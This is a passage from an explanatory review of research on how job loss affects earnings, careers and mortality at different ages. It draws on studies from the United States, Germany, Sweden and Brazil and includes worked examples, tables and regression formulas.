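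The choice of denominator matters here too, because a man of 55 has less income ahead of him than a man of 30. When Leenders and Wallenius measured losses against income over the whole working life, discounted back to age 25, the losses no longer rose with age. The case that older workers lose most is stronger if the measure is how well someone can live after losing the job. In the model, losing a job at 35 does as much harm as a 20 percent cut in consumption for the rest of life, and losing one at 50 does as much as a cut of roughly 35 percent.

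### Whether a lower risk of job loss makes up for it

Older workers lose their jobs less often, but the difference is too small to offset their larger losses. In the survey that Johnson and Mommaerts used, 3.5 percent of employed men aged 50 to 61 lost their jobs through displacement over 12 months, compared with 4.1 percent of men aged 25 to 34. The older men's risk was about 15 percent lower, but the five-year German losses are roughly twice as large for older workers. A lower risk of displacement also doesn't reduce the loss for someone who has already been displaced.

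Older workers' lower risk also comes from tenure rather than age. They had been with their employers for 11.1 years on average, compared with 3.1 for the younger workers, and each extra year of service cut the monthly risk of displacement by about 5 percent. Once Johnson and Mommaerts accounted for tenure, pay, industry and other characteristics, men aged 50 to 61 were 24 percent more likely to lose their jobs than men aged 25 to 34. Among women, the difference was not significant.

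A man in his fifties needs about 4.6 years with an employer before his risk falls below that of an otherwise identical new recruit aged 25 to 34. A man who finds a new job at 55 after a layoff starts without the protection of tenure and is close to 60 by the time he has earned it back.

Even a low yearly risk of job loss adds up. Gosselin and Johnson (2018), in *How Secure Is Employment at Older Ages?*, followed Americans from 1992 to 2016 and found that about half of those in steady full-time work at ages 51 to 54 later suffered an involuntary, employer-related separation that cut their earnings for years or led to long-term unemployment. A constant risk of 3.5 percent a year would give a cumulative risk of only about 40 percent after 14 years, even counting separations that did little damage, so Gosselin and Johnson probably count some job losses that the other survey leaves out. On either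 measure, a worker in their early fifties has a substantial chance of losing a job before 65.

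## The case that young workers lose as much or more

Bartal, Becard and Bertheau (2024) argue in *Age and the U-Shaped Cost of Job Loss* that people displaced in their twenties lose a larger share of their future earnings than people displaced in their thirties, and that the share rises again from the forties onwards. A 25-year-old's pay is low but about to grow quickly, and losing a job interrupts that growth. This U shape differs from the usual finding, reported in IZA World of Labor's *Job loss is not always a disaster—but for some, it is*, that older workers lose more than younger ones.

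Bartal and colleagues report a U shape in the United States, Germany and Brazil. The American figures come from Davis and von Wachter, who did not comment on the pattern. The table shows these present-value losses for men, next to the results of a model Bartal and colleagues built to explain them.

| Age at displacement | Years counted | Loss, all years | Loss, recessions only | Model, ten years counted |
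|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | 20 | 9.8% | 22.0% | up to 15% at age 25 |
| 31–40 | 20 | 7.7% | 16.0% | 10% at age 35 |
| 41–50 | 15 | 15.9% | 21.9% | 17% at age 45 |
| 51–60 | 10 | 24.0% | 31.1% | 25% at age 55 |

On this measure, men in their twenties lose more than men in their thirties but much less than men in their fifties. They lose the most only when the loss is measured in years of previous pay.

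### How the model produces a U

The model is a simulated labour market whose pay, unemployment and hiring roughly match American figures at different ages. Workers enter it at 20 and leave at 65. Pay is proportional to skill, which rises in steps worth about a fifth of a beginner's pay, up to just over twice the starting level. Workers below that ceiling have a one-in-four chance of moving up a step each quarter they are in work, and those out of work have a one-in-two chance of dropping a step each quarter. A worker who spends a year without a job therefore loses up to two steps on average, and also misses the one they would have gained.

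Jobs also become safer as skill rises. The model's settings imply that about 3.5 percent of the least skilled workers lose their jobs each quarter, compared with 2.6 percent of the most skilled. A young worker who loses a job and some skill with it is therefore more likely to lose the next job. This matters less for a 40-year-old, who has already had most of their raises and can still find work fairly easily.

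Two other factors matter more later in life. When older workers are laid off, a larger share of their skills may be useless to other employers. Firms also have fewer years to earn back the cost of hiring someone close to retirement, so they open fewer jobs for people that age.

Bartal and colleagues switched off one part of the model at a time to see how the U-shaped curve of losses by age changed. With everyone's skill held at the average, so that nobody's pay grew, losses simply rose with age. Giving all workers the same risk of losing a job flattened the left side of the U. When workers kept their skills while unemployed, the young lost less and the curve looked more like a J. When displacement no longer destroyed firm-specific skills, losses fell steadily with age, so older workers' high losses in the model come mainly from losing those skills.

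The last result is weak evidence about real workers, because Bartal and colleagues assumed that skills become less transferable with age and did not measure whether they do. In their model all firms are also alike, so it leaves out the pay premiums workers lose by moving to lower-paying employers. But missed skill growth seems to matter even when a model includes better and worse employers. *The Cost of Job Loss* (Burdett, Carrillo-Tudela and Coles, 2020) estimated such a model on German data and found that the skills workers failed to build while unemployed were the largest part of the cost. That estimate is for workers in general, so it supports the mechanism but not the U shape.

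### Two workers over ten years

A simpler case isolates the effect of missed growth. Suppose a worker spends one year without a job and then resumes at the old wage, so that every later raise arrives a year late. If w₁ to w₁₀ are the wages the worker would have earned over ten years, then

share lost = 1 − (βw₁ + β²w₂ + … + β⁹w₉) ÷ (w₁ + βw₂ + … + β⁹w₁₀)

Here β is the value today of a dollar received next year, or 1/1.05 at a discount rate of 5 percent. The second bracket is the wages the worker expected to earn, and the first is the same wages, each a year late and without the last one. Bartal and colleagues prove that the share lost falls with age if skill grows by the same amount every year, because each raise is then a smaller percentage of pay than the one before.

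Suppose a 28-year-old earns $40,000 and her pay grows 5 percent a year. That rate is realistic early in a career. *The Persistent Effects of Initial Labor Market Conditions for Young Adults* (von Wachter, 2020) reports average wage growth of about 60 percent over the first ten years of work. At a 5 percent discount rate, her pay in each of the next ten years is worth $40,000 today. If she is out of work for the first year and returns at $40,000, she loses that year's pay and about $1,900 in each of the other nine, or about $57,000 in total. A 52-year-old on a flat $80,000 who also returns at the same wage loses only the first year's pay.

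| Worker | Wage on return | Expected over ten years | Loss | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 28, on $40,000 | $40,000 | $400,000 | $57,000 | 14% |
| Aged 28, on $40,000 | $32,000 | $400,000 | $126,000 | 31% |
| Aged 52, on $80,000 | $80,000 | $649,000 | $80,000 | 12% |
| Aged 52, on $80,000 | $64,000 | $649,000 | $194,000 | 30% |

The younger worker loses a slightly larger share whether both return at their old wage or both take a 20 percent cut. Even if the 28-year-old's pay had been growing by 10 percent a year, the loss would be only about 16 percent. Missed growth alone therefore explains little of the U in the model, and much of the young worker's extra loss must come from decaying skills and further job losses.

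The wage on return has a much larger effect. If the 28-year-old returns at the old wage, the 52-year-old loses a larger percentage after a pay cut of little more than 2 percent. Johnson and Mommaerts found median cuts of 20 percent for men aged 50 to 61 and 2 percent for men aged 25 to 34. With those cuts, the older worker in the example loses 30 percent and the younger one 16 percent. Older people also tend to be out of work for longer, which would widen the difference.

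The loss also depends on the younger worker's later raises. An employer might offer a 29-year-old with the usual qualifications the $42,000 that people of that age normally earn. The worker would then have lost only one year's pay, or 10 percent. So the young lose more than the old only if they stay behind their own age group and older workers recover most of their former pay.

### How solid the U shape is

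The American figures cover more years for the younger groups than for the older ones, and a longer period usually lowers the percentage loss. For example, if the 28-year-old's pay levels off after ten years, the 14 percent loss becomes 8 percent over 20 years. The uneven periods therefore make the losses of the young look smaller relative to those of older men than they would over a common period.

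In expansions, the average loss in Davis and von Wachter's records started at 25 percent of previous earnings and settled at around 10 percent after ten years. If losses follow a similar path here, counting ten years instead of 20 raises the average loss by about a fifth. With this rough correction, men in their twenties would lose about 12 percent, men in their thirties 9 percent, men in their forties 18 percent and men in their fifties still 24 percent. The losses would still form a U shape by age, and the difference between the twenties and the thirties can't come from the length of the count, which is 20 years for both.

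The uneven periods make it harder to judge how well the model fits. The model counts ten years for everyone and predicts a loss of up to 15 percent at age 25, well above the American figure of 9.8 percent. Part of that gap is to be expected when comparing ten years with 20. For the same reason, the close agreement at other ages is weaker evidence for the model than it seems.

Bartal and colleagues counted ten years of losses for workers of every age in Germany and Brazil and still found a U-shaped pattern by age. But Leenders and Wallenius, who also used German records, found that earnings losses generally rise with age. They measured the loss in particular years after displacement instead of a ten-year total, and they included men with only one year's tenure, whereas Bartal and colleagues required three. These differences may explain the disagreement, but the German evidence for a U remains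 doubtful until someone applies both methods to the same workers.

The tenure rule also means that the young Americans in the figures are unusual for their age. A man displaced at 24 is counted only if he had worked for the same firm since he was about 21 and the firm had at least 50 employees. Many people that age have never held a job that long. Davis and von Wachter note that workers with under three years' tenure also lose earnings, but they don't give enough detail to show whether the U-shaped pattern would hold if those workers were included.

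A survey that followed young Americans had more hopeful results. In *The Long-Term Costs of Job Displacement for Young Adult Workers*, Kletzer and Fairlie (2003) compared the earnings of those who lost jobs with what they would have earned otherwise. The losses were large for three years but had narrowed by the fifth to 9 percent for men and 12.5 percent for women. The long-tenure workers in Pennsylvania, most of them older, were still earning more than a quarter less than expected after five years. However, the young men's hourly wages were still 21 percent below the expected level, so some may have made up lost earnings by working longer hours.

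The cost of losing a job may also depend on the size of the layoff. In *Reconsidering the Cost of Job Loss*, Cederlöf (2025) used a Swedish rule that employers lay off their newest staff first, which makes some workers much more likely to lose their jobs than others with slightly longer service. Only workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs had permanent losses, while those laid off in smaller rounds recovered fully. The American figures come entirely from mass layoffs, so they probably overstate the cost of a smaller layoff to workers of any age.

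### Losing a job in a recession

The best evidence that young workers lose as much comes from recessions. The loss for men in their twenties rises from 7.8 percent in expansions to 22.0 percent in recessions, slightly above the 21.9 percent for men in their forties. For men in their fifties, it rises only from 23.1 to 31.1 percent. In a recession, men in their twenties lose the equivalent of 4.0 years of previous pay, compared with 2.1 years for men in their fifties. The younger men also lose more in dollars, $117,000 against $108,000, though their loss accumulates over more than twice as many years.

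Bartal and colleagues simulated a two-year recession by doubling the rate of job loss and halving the rate at which unemployed people found work. The simulated loss at age 25 rose to 22 percent. Young workers lost more skill because they were unemployed for longer, which left them in less secure jobs afterwards.

The recession figures in Davis and von Wachter's study come from only about three years, or 12 percent of the period from 1980 to 2005, and the early 1980s were exceptionally bad. Still, the difference between expansions and recessions for the youngest men is large enough that it probably isn't just chance. Younger men were also generally more likely to lose their jobs in a mass layoff.

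### Starting work in a recession

Young people can miss years of pay growth without losing a job. In a recession, firms hire fewer people, and those who leave school or college then start in worse jobs or find none. Hiring cuts can do similar harm without a recession, so the fall in young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs since 2022 is relevant here. Although these new entrants are not displaced workers, they provide cleaner evidence of the harm done by a bad start, because no earlier employer could have picked out the weaker ones for dismissal.

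Researchers compare the later earnings of people who started work in different American states and years, using the unemployment rate at the time. They adjust for the usual differences between states and for national economic ups and downs, so the estimate depends on whether people who started work when their own state was doing unusually badly earned less in later years. Some students respond to a recession by staying in college longer or moving to another state, so researchers often use the unemployment rate at the time those students would normally have graduated.

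In a typical recession, when unemployment rises by 3 or 4 percentage points, people entering the labor market earn about 10 to 15 percent less at first, according to von Wachter's review of this research. The loss is somewhat smaller for college graduates, somewhat larger for people who finished only high school, and particularly large for non-white workers. The loss usually fades over 10 to 15 years.

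Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, who studied college graduates in Canada, attribute the slow recovery to the firms where people start. Schwandt and von Wachter (2020) explain in *Socio-Economic Decline and Death* that graduates who enter in a bad year are more likely to begin at a lower-paying firm and then look for a better one. By the time they find it, people who graduated in a better year have been building skills at such firms for longer. Workers have about seven employers on average in the first ten years of their careers, so most have several chances to catch up.

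That recovery is a good reason to think a bad start does less damage than losing an established job. Davis and von Wachter found that men displaced in recessions still earned 15 to 20 percent less than expected 10 to 20 years later, by which time most entrants have caught up. *Bad Times, Bad Jobs?*, a study of German entrants published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, estimates that a typical recession costs them 6 percent of their earnings over 15 years. Better working conditions and other non-pay benefits make up for about a quarter of that loss.

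Some people do not catch up, which the average does not show. In *Unlucky Cohorts*, Schwandt and von Wachter (2019) studied Americans who entered work between 1976 and 2015. They found lasting losses, especially among less advantaged entrants, and extra government support only partly offset those losses. Some highly educated people do not recover either. Von Wachter points out that PhD economists who graduate in a bad year may start in a different kind of job and never return to their original path.

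Even those who catch up may fall behind again. In their 2020 study, Schwandt and von Wachter followed people who started work around the American recession of 1982 for up to 30 years. Annual earnings were initially 2.5 to 4 percent lower for each extra percentage point of unemployment at entry. The gap closed within ten years but reopened 15 to 20 years after graduation and stayed at about 1 percent. By then, those who had started when unemployment was higher were earning less per hour and were more likely to report a disability that limited their work.

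The 1982 entrants faced unemployment 3.9 percentage points higher than normal, which cost them about 5 percent of the present value of their earnings up to age 50. That is about half the percentage lost by men displaced in their twenties. But it is an average across everyone who entered that year, including those who found a good job at once, so a mild loss per person can still add up to a large total. In September 2020, von Wachter projected in *Lost Generations* that new American entrants would lose about $320 billion over ten years because of the COVID-19 crisis. He projected lifetime losses of up to $2 trillion for the most vulnerable job losers.

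### Deaths in midlife

Schwandt and von Wachter also found that people who had entered work in a year of high unemployment were more likely to die in middle age. They used death records for Americans born between 1960 and 1967. Because these records don't show where or when anyone started work, the researchers used each group's state and year of birth, and typical patterns of schooling and migration, to estimate the unemployment rate it would have faced. This method also reduces the distortion from people who moved or delayed graduation because of a recession.

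People who entered the labor market when unemployment was higher had slightly lower mortality at 19 and 20, mainly because fewer died in accidents. Their mortality then differed little from that of other entrants until their late thirties, when it began to rise above it. By age 49, each extra percentage point of unemployment at entry went with about one additional death a year per 10,000 people, compared with an average of 31 deaths per 10,000 at ages 46 to 49. The increase came from heart disease, liver disease, lung cancer and drug overdoses, and there was no long-term effect on suicides.

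A state that was doing badly in 1982 might have kept doing badly, and the later decline could have caused the deaths. Schwandt and von Wachter therefore accounted for each state's current unemployment and share of manufacturing jobs, and the main result held. This makes the bad start a more likely cause, though the records aren't enough to tell whether it led to the deaths through lower pay, family breakdown, smoking and drinking, or some mixture.

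The effect on life expectancy depends mostly on mortality after age 49, where the study ends. If the higher mortality continues for the rest of their lives, the 1982 entrants lose six to nine months on average, roughly half of what Sullivan and von Wachter estimated for displaced men in Pennsylvania. If it stops at 49, they lose 0.6 months. The oldest people in the study turned 66 in 2026, so newer death records could already show which estimate is closer.

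## The case that age predicts little about who is harmed

Thirty workers with at least two years' service lost their jobs when a heating and air-conditioning firm in West Germany closed in 2000. All but one had completed an apprenticeship, and 20 worked in the same trade. In the third year after the closure, they earned on average about €18,000 less than they would have without it, a loss equal to 38 percent of their previous pay. But Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025) found in *Adjusters and Casualties* that few workers' losses were close to this average. About a third suffered sharp losses at once, while others soon earned as much as they would have without the closure, or more.

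Hanushek and colleagues argue in IZA World of Labor that broad characteristics such as age or education do not show who will fare badly after losing a job. They accept that older workers lose more on average, but say that people of the same age fare so differently that the average predicts little about any one of them.

### A comparison for each worker

Researchers need a separate comparison for every displaced worker to see how losses vary between people. Hanushek and colleagues built one for each of 15,500 West Germans aged 21 to 55 whose firms closed between 2000 and 2005. The firms had at least 50 employees, and the workers had been there for at least two years.

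For each displaced worker, they first looked for people at surviving firms with the same sex, education, broad industry and occupation. They kept the 20 whose earnings over the previous five years had been closest to the displaced worker's. They then gave each of the 20 a weight, so that the weighted average matched the displaced worker's age, firm size and past earnings as closely as possible. Economists call this average a synthetic control, and it works like an invented twin who kept the job. The estimated loss in any year is the twin's earnings minus the displaced worker's:

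lossᵢₜ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼYⱼₜ − Yᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is what displaced worker i earned in year t, Yⱼₜ is what comparison worker j earned that year, and wᵢⱼ is the weight on worker j. Suppose the best-matching twin is 60 percent a worker who earns €50,000 that year and 40 percent a worker who earns €40,000. The twin then earns €46,000, and a displaced worker who earns €36,000 has lost €10,000.

Any single estimate is rough, because a twin built from past earnings can't account for a promotion or an illness that would have happened anyway. Hanushek and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only from the full distribution of losses.

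### A minority with very large losses

Over five years, displaced workers lost an average of 1.26 years of their previous pay. The most common loss was only 0.28 years, a little over three months' pay. A minority lost several years' pay, which pulled the average up.

Workers aged 45 and over lost 1.5 years' pay on average, compared with 1.1 years for those aged 30 and under, but losses in the two groups overlapped heavily. Hanushek and colleagues calculated how much of the variance in losses, meaning their spread around the average, each characteristic explained. Age and sex together explained 1.7 percent, occupation 3.7 percent and the closing firm 12.8 percent. Everything they could observe about workers before the closure explained about 17 percent.

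Some of the other 83 percent is unrelated to displacement. When Hanushek and colleagues repeated the calculation for people who had kept their jobs, their earnings also drifted away from their twins', though by less. Severe losses were much more common among displaced workers, so displacement must have caused most of the severe losses in that group. About 23 percent of displaced workers earned more than their twins over five years, but this can't be taken as the share who benefited from losing their jobs, because about half of people who keep their jobs should also earn more than their twins by chance.

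Hanushek and colleagues answer the worry about noise by noting that the same characteristics explain about 70 percent of the variance in the twins' earnings. But a twin's earnings are usually an average across several people, whose good and bad luck partly cancels out. A displaced worker's earnings reflect all of that person's luck, so the 17 percent probably understates how predictable the harm from displacement is.

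### How those who recovered differ

Hanushek and colleagues call the quarter of workers with the smallest losses "adjusters" and the quarter with the largest losses "casualties". The two groups were nearly the same age on average, but they changed jobs at different times.

| | Adjusters | Casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Average age at closure | 37.2 | 38.8 |
| Changed industry in the first year | over 60% | about 30% |
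| Changed occupation in the first year | about 40% | about 30% |
| Changes of industry over five years | 1.30 | 1.47 |
| Changes of occupation over five years | 0.84 | 1.34 |
| Changes of region over five years | 0.49 | 0.38 |

Adjusters moved to new jobs quickly and then stayed in them. They were also more likely to find work in another region soon after the closure. Casualties kept changing jobs for years, and 23 percent of them still had no work at all in the fifth year. The pattern was much the same among 855 pairs of adjusters and casualties who had left the same firm and shared an occupation, sex and age group. In these pairs, however, adjusters and casualties changed region about equally often over five years.

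The evidence does not show that casualties were unwilling to switch industries. Only about 40 percent of them had a new job in the first year, but three-quarters of those who did had changed industry, a higher share than among adjusters. Most of the casualties who hadn't switched had no new job at all. Hanushek and colleagues sorted people by how much they lost, so people counted as adjusters partly because they found work quickly. The researchers present the comparison as descriptive and do not claim that moving quickly caused the recovery.

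### What Swedish records can predict

Another method is to measure how much of the variation in earnings losses researchers could have predicted before the closure. Athey, Simon and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* for about 180,000 Swedes aged 24 to 60 with at least three years' tenure, who lost their jobs in 21,000 workplace closures between 1997 and 2014. They matched each worker with three similar workers at surviving workplaces and found an average earnings loss of 24 percent in the first year and 8 percent after ten years.

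Athey and colleagues predicted individual losses with a causal forest, which averages the results of 2,000 decision trees. Each tree takes a random sample of displaced workers and their matches, and splits it in two at the characteristic and cut-off that make the effect of displacement differ most between the two sides, for example above and below age 50. It then splits each side again, and continues until it has many small groups. One part of the sample determines the splits and another part supplies the estimated losses, so that a chance pattern in the first part isn't mistaken for a real difference. They gave the forest about 40 characteristics of workers, jobs, industries and places, and predicted each person's loss from trees that had used no data from that person's workplace.

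The predictions distinguished well between workers who lost a lot and workers who lost little. The tenth of workers with the largest predicted losses actually lost 46 percent of their earnings in the first year, and the tenth with the smallest lost 5.9 percent. Over seven years, the first group lost about two years' pay and the second a little over four months' pay.

Age was one of the strongest predictors of how much workers lost. The quarter of workers with the largest predicted losses were about 51 on average, and the quarter with the smallest were about 36. Athey and colleagues divided workers into 80 groups by age and years of schooling. Older workers lost more at every level of schooling, and less educated workers lost more at every age. Young workers with a degree lost under 10 percent, while the oldest workers who had not finished high school lost over 40 percent.

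But the differences within these groups were as large as those between them. In nearly all 80 groups, the forest identified a quarter of workers who lost more than 30 percent and another who lost less than 15 percent. The worst-hit quarter of 30-year-old graduates lost more than the least-affected quarter of 55-year-olds with only compulsory schooling. This is stronger evidence against relying on age alone than the German variance figures, because the forest predicted these differences in advance and luck can't account for them.

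### Industry and place

Much of the variation in losses within an age group comes from where people live and the conditions in their industry. To separate these effects from differences in who works there, Athey and colleagues used the forest to predict what the same workers would lose in each industry and each local labour market. They then ranked industries and places by these predicted losses and measured what workers displaced there had actually lost. They also ranked workers by the losses predicted from their personal and job characteristics, holding market conditions fixed.

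| First-year earnings loss, ranked by | Worst quarter | Best quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Worker and job characteristics | 37% | 10% |
| Industry | 32% | 17% |
| Local labour market | 30% | 17% |

The industries in the worst quarter were all in manufacturing. The worst places were thinly populated and had average unemployment of 10.4 percent, compared with 6.3 percent in the best places. Even in the worst places, displacement raised the share of people who moved to another local labour market by only about 2 percentage points.

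Bad markets hurt already vulnerable workers most. The quarter of workers with the worst personal and job characteristics lost 49 percent in the worst markets and 23 percent in the best. The quarter with the best characteristics lost 14 percent and 7 percent. Vulnerable workers therefore lost more in good markets than resilient workers did in bad ones. The vulnerable workers were older on average, but they also had less schooling and longer tenure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age.

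How well age predicts harm also depends on which loss researchers measure, and age seems to predict who will struggle to find a job better than who will take a pay cut. In *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Earnings Losses After Job Displacement*, Gulyas and Pytka (2019) also used a causal forest, with data from Austria. They found that the pay premium at the old firm was the most important predictor of lower wages, while age was the most important predictor of lost employment. The Swedish results fit this, since the largest earnings losses there came mainly from people who were out of work.

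### Little variance explained, large difference in risk

A characteristic can explain almost none of the variance in losses and still mark a large difference in risk. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older workers lose their jobs. Ten of the younger workers and 20 of the older ones lose four years' pay, and everyone else loses half a year's pay. The older workers then face twice the risk of a severe loss, and their average loss is 1.2 years' pay compared with 0.85. Yet age explains only about 2 percent of the variance:

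share explained = (0.20 − 0.15)² ÷ (0.15 × 0.85) = 0.0025 ÷ 0.1275 ≈ 2%

Here 0.15 is the share of all 200 workers with a severe loss, and 0.20 is the share among the older workers. The numerator is the variance between the age groups. The younger group's share, 0.10, is equally far from 0.15, so it gives the same square. The denominator is the total variance of an outcome that happens to 15 percent of people. It is much larger than the numerator because most of the variation lies within each age group, where some people have a severe loss and most do not.

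Age and sex explained 1.7 percent in Germany, close to the 2 percent in this example. The risk of severe loss could therefore double between age groups there, though the German figure doesn't show that it does.

### Predicting one person's loss and targeting a policy

In this example, age would be a poor guide to what will happen to any one person. A caseworker who predicted a severe loss for every older worker would be wrong 80 times out of 100. But a support programme with 100 places would reach 20 of the 30 severe cases if it gave every place to an older worker, and only about 15 if it chose people at random.

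Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* that targeting by worker or firm characteristics may miss those who most need help. The programme in the example does miss ten severe cases, but targeting can still do better than chance. In the paper's causal forest analysis of German data, earnings fell in the first year by 47 percent for the tenth of workers with the largest predicted losses and by 11 percent for the tenth with the smallest. That is a large difference given how little of the variance these characteristics explain.

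Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, trained a model to predict how long German jobseekers would stay unemployed from their job histories, demographic details and most recent jobs. It explained only 15 percent of the variance. But if an employment office had screened the quarter of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells, it would have found 56 percent of those who went on to be unemployed for over a year, compared with 25 percent if it had screened a random quarter. A decision tree simple enough to print on one sheet of paper did nearly as well.

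Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also found that, at this level of accuracy, an office usually gains more by screening additional people than by improving the model by the same amount, unless the extra screening costs much more. However, the best investment depends on a programme's existing capacity and data, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues 2026), a follow-up study of German employment services and cash transfers in Ethiopia.

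Athey and colleagues tested age as a targeting rule on the fifth of closures they had held out of the earlier analysis. Workers chosen at random lost 22 percent of their earnings in the first year. The oldest quarter lost 33 percent, and the quarter chosen by the full forest lost 40 percent. On a measure that combines results for programmes of different sizes, targeting by age alone achieved about half of the forest's advantage over random selection. Schooling and manufacturing each did slightly worse than age, and population density did worse still. Manufacturing workers chosen at random lost about 33 percent, roughly the same as the oldest quarter.

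The best rule using only two characteristics combined age with how routine a worker's job was. For a programme covering about a tenth of displaced workers, it selected everyone over 59, and people aged 51 to 58 in highly routine jobs. This rule may exaggerate the need among the oldest, because some of them will have chosen to retire.

### Whether age is a hidden variable

The average loss hides a substantial difference between age groups, but age does not explain most of the variation in who is harmed. Some of its predictive power may come from tenure, schooling or routine work, since a causal forest finds characteristics that predict losses but does not show which of them cause the harm.

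Researchers could narrow the disagreement with records they already have. They could report the share of people in each age group who lose, say, more than half of their expected earnings over five years, comparing people with the same tenure, industry and local labour market. That would show how much the risk differs by age, which averages and shares of variance do not show. They could also include people with less than two years' tenure, whom both studies leave out.

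The unexplained variation is harder to study. By linking workers' records to data on their health, savings and job applications, researchers could see how much of what now looks like luck is predictable. But the people who lose the most may not gain the most from help. A trial could settle this by offering the same support to displaced workers of all ages, chosen by lottery, and comparing how much it reduced losses in each age group.

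## Health and mortality after job loss

Men who lose a long-held job are more likely to die over the following years than similar men who keep theirs. Researchers have found this in Pennsylvania, several European countries and Brazil, though most studies that include women find little or no effect on women's mortality. Which age group suffers most depends on the measure, as it does with earnings. Layoffs can raise young men's death rate by a larger percentage but still cause more deaths among older men, because older men's death rate is much higher to begin with.

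### Pennsylvania men over 25 years

Sullivan and von Wachter matched the Pennsylvania earnings records to nationwide Social Security death records. Their 2009 article covers 21,573 men who had the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. About a third of them lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 1980 and 1986. Too few women had stayed with one employer that long to be analyzed separately.

Displaced men had higher death rates even before statistical adjustment. From 1987 to 1993, 5.2 of every 1,000 displaced men died each year, compared with 3.7 of every 1,000 other men. From 2000 to 2006, the rates were 11.9 and 10.3. Displacement was associated with about 1.5 extra deaths a year per 1,000 men in both periods, but the percentage difference fell from 40 to 16 because the men were older and the normal death rate had risen.

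Before the layoffs, the displaced men had earned slightly less than the others and more of them had worked in steel. Sullivan and von Wachter adjusted for such differences with a logistic regression:

ln[pᵢₜ / (1 − pᵢₜ)] = δDᵢₜ + βxᵢ + χₐ + φₜ

- pᵢₜ is the probability that man i dies in year t, given that he was alive at the end of the year before.
- Dᵢₜ equals 1 if he has already lost his job in a mass layoff, and 0 otherwise.
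- xᵢ holds the level and variability of his earnings in 1974–79 and, in most versions, his industry. β is the set of weights on them.
- χₐ and φₜ take out the effects of age and calendar year.
- δ is the effect of displacement. Few men die in any one year, so a δ of 0.13 means a death rate roughly 13 percent higher. The shortcut understates large effects: a δ of 0.69 means that the rate doubles.

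Sullivan and von Wachter estimate that death rates are 50 to 100 percent higher than expected in the year after displacement and still 10 to 15 percent higher 20 years later. A man displaced at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy if the increase lasted for the rest of his life. Valuing a life at $5 million, they estimate that losing 1.5 years costs about $100,000, in addition to roughly $200,000 in lost earnings.

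Sullivan and von Wachter's 2007 working paper, which followed deaths only to 2002, estimated that displacement raised the death rate by about 28 percent on average over the whole period, compared with 17 percent in the article. Much of the difference probably arises because the article leaves out everyone who died in the year of their firm's layoff. A man who dies while still employed disappears from the payroll, so in a year of mass layoffs he looks like someone who lost his job. But the exclusion also removes some men who did lose their jobs and died soon after, so 17 percent may be a little low.

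Employers might also have dismissed their least healthy workers. To check, Sullivan and von Wachter compared the whole workforces of firms with and without mass layoffs, as Davis and von Wachter did for earnings. The results, scaled up to allow for the men who stayed, imply that displacement more than doubled the death rate in the year of the layoff. The estimated long-run increase was again around 10 to 15 percent, but it is too imprecise to rule out no long-run effect. The evidence is therefore stronger for a rise in deaths soon after the layoff than for a permanent increase.

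### Which ages lose most

In the working paper, the percentage increase in the death rate was largest for men displaced in their thirties and fell with age to nearly zero for those displaced in their sixties. Years of life lost follow a similar pattern in the working paper but vary much less with age in the article.

| Age at displacement | Rise in death rate, 2007 paper | Years of life lost, 2007 paper | Years of life lost, 2009 article | Share of remaining life lost, 2009 article |
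|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 31% | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.4% |
| 40 | 27% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 4.1% |
| 50 | 22% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 5.0% |

(The rises in the death rate are for men displaced in their thirties, forties and fifties. The last column divides the years lost by the years a man of that age could otherwise expect to live.)

Sullivan and von Wachter suggest that pensions and benefits cushion men close to retirement. Americans can draw Social Security from 62, many of these men had company pensions, and disability benefits become easier to get at 55. Younger men have no comparable income to fall back on. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by comparing men with and without a company pension. Even men displaced after 60 had much higher death rates in the first few years, although their long-run increase was close to zero.

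Earnings losses and mortality effects can therefore peak at different ages. Davis and von Wachter found the largest percentage loss of earnings among men in their fifties, whose death rate rose less than that of men in their thirties. But this mismatch depends partly on how researchers measure earnings losses. In the article's own calculation, the present value of lost earnings, like the mortality effect, falls with age, from 12.3 percent for men displaced at 30 to 3.8 percent at 55, because older men have fewer working years in which to lose pay.

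### The same percentage at 30, 45 and 60

The normal death rate rises so steeply with age that equal percentages conceal very different numbers of deaths. Among the Pennsylvania men who kept their jobs, it went from 3.7 per 1,000 when they were about 48 on average to 10.3 per 1,000 when they were about 61. That is growth of about 8 percent for each year of age. Extending the same growth rate backwards gives approximate death rates for younger men. (The figure for 30 is the least reliable, since young men die in accidents more often than this method implies.)

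| Age | Normal deaths a year per 10,000 men | Extra deaths if the rate is 75% higher | Extra deaths if the rate is 13% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| 45 | 28 | 21 | 4 |
| 60 | 91 | 68 | 12 |

The death rate at 60 is about ten times the rate at 30, so a layoff would have to raise the rate by about ten times as large a percentage at 30 to cause as many deaths that year. Sullivan and von Wachter found no difference nearly that large between ages in the first few years after job loss.

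So why do younger men lose at least as many years of life? The reason is that the calculation assumes the higher death rate never goes away. If the normal rate grows by a proportion b with each year of age, and displacement raises it permanently by a proportion r, then

years of life lost ≈ ln(1 + r) ÷ b

With r = 0.13 and b = 0.08, the loss is about 1.5 years, because a displaced man permanently has the death rate of someone that much older. Age at displacement hardly matters in this formula, since most men die after 60 whether they lost the job at 30 or 50, which is why the article's estimates differ so little by age.

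The result changes if the 13 percent increase ends after 25 years, about as long as anyone in the study was followed. With the same death rates, a man displaced at 30 would then lose about 0.3 years of life and a man displaced at 50 about 0.7 years, because the younger man would be only 55 when the extra risk ended, before most deaths occur. Whether the young lose more years therefore depends on whether the extra risk lasts into old age, but the Pennsylvania men displaced at 30 were still in their fifties when the death records ended.

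### Europe and Brazil

American workers often lose health insurance along with their jobs, and in the 1980s the Pennsylvania men had a weaker safety net than most Europeans. If money and medical care fully explained the harm to health from job loss, that harm should be much smaller in northern Europe.

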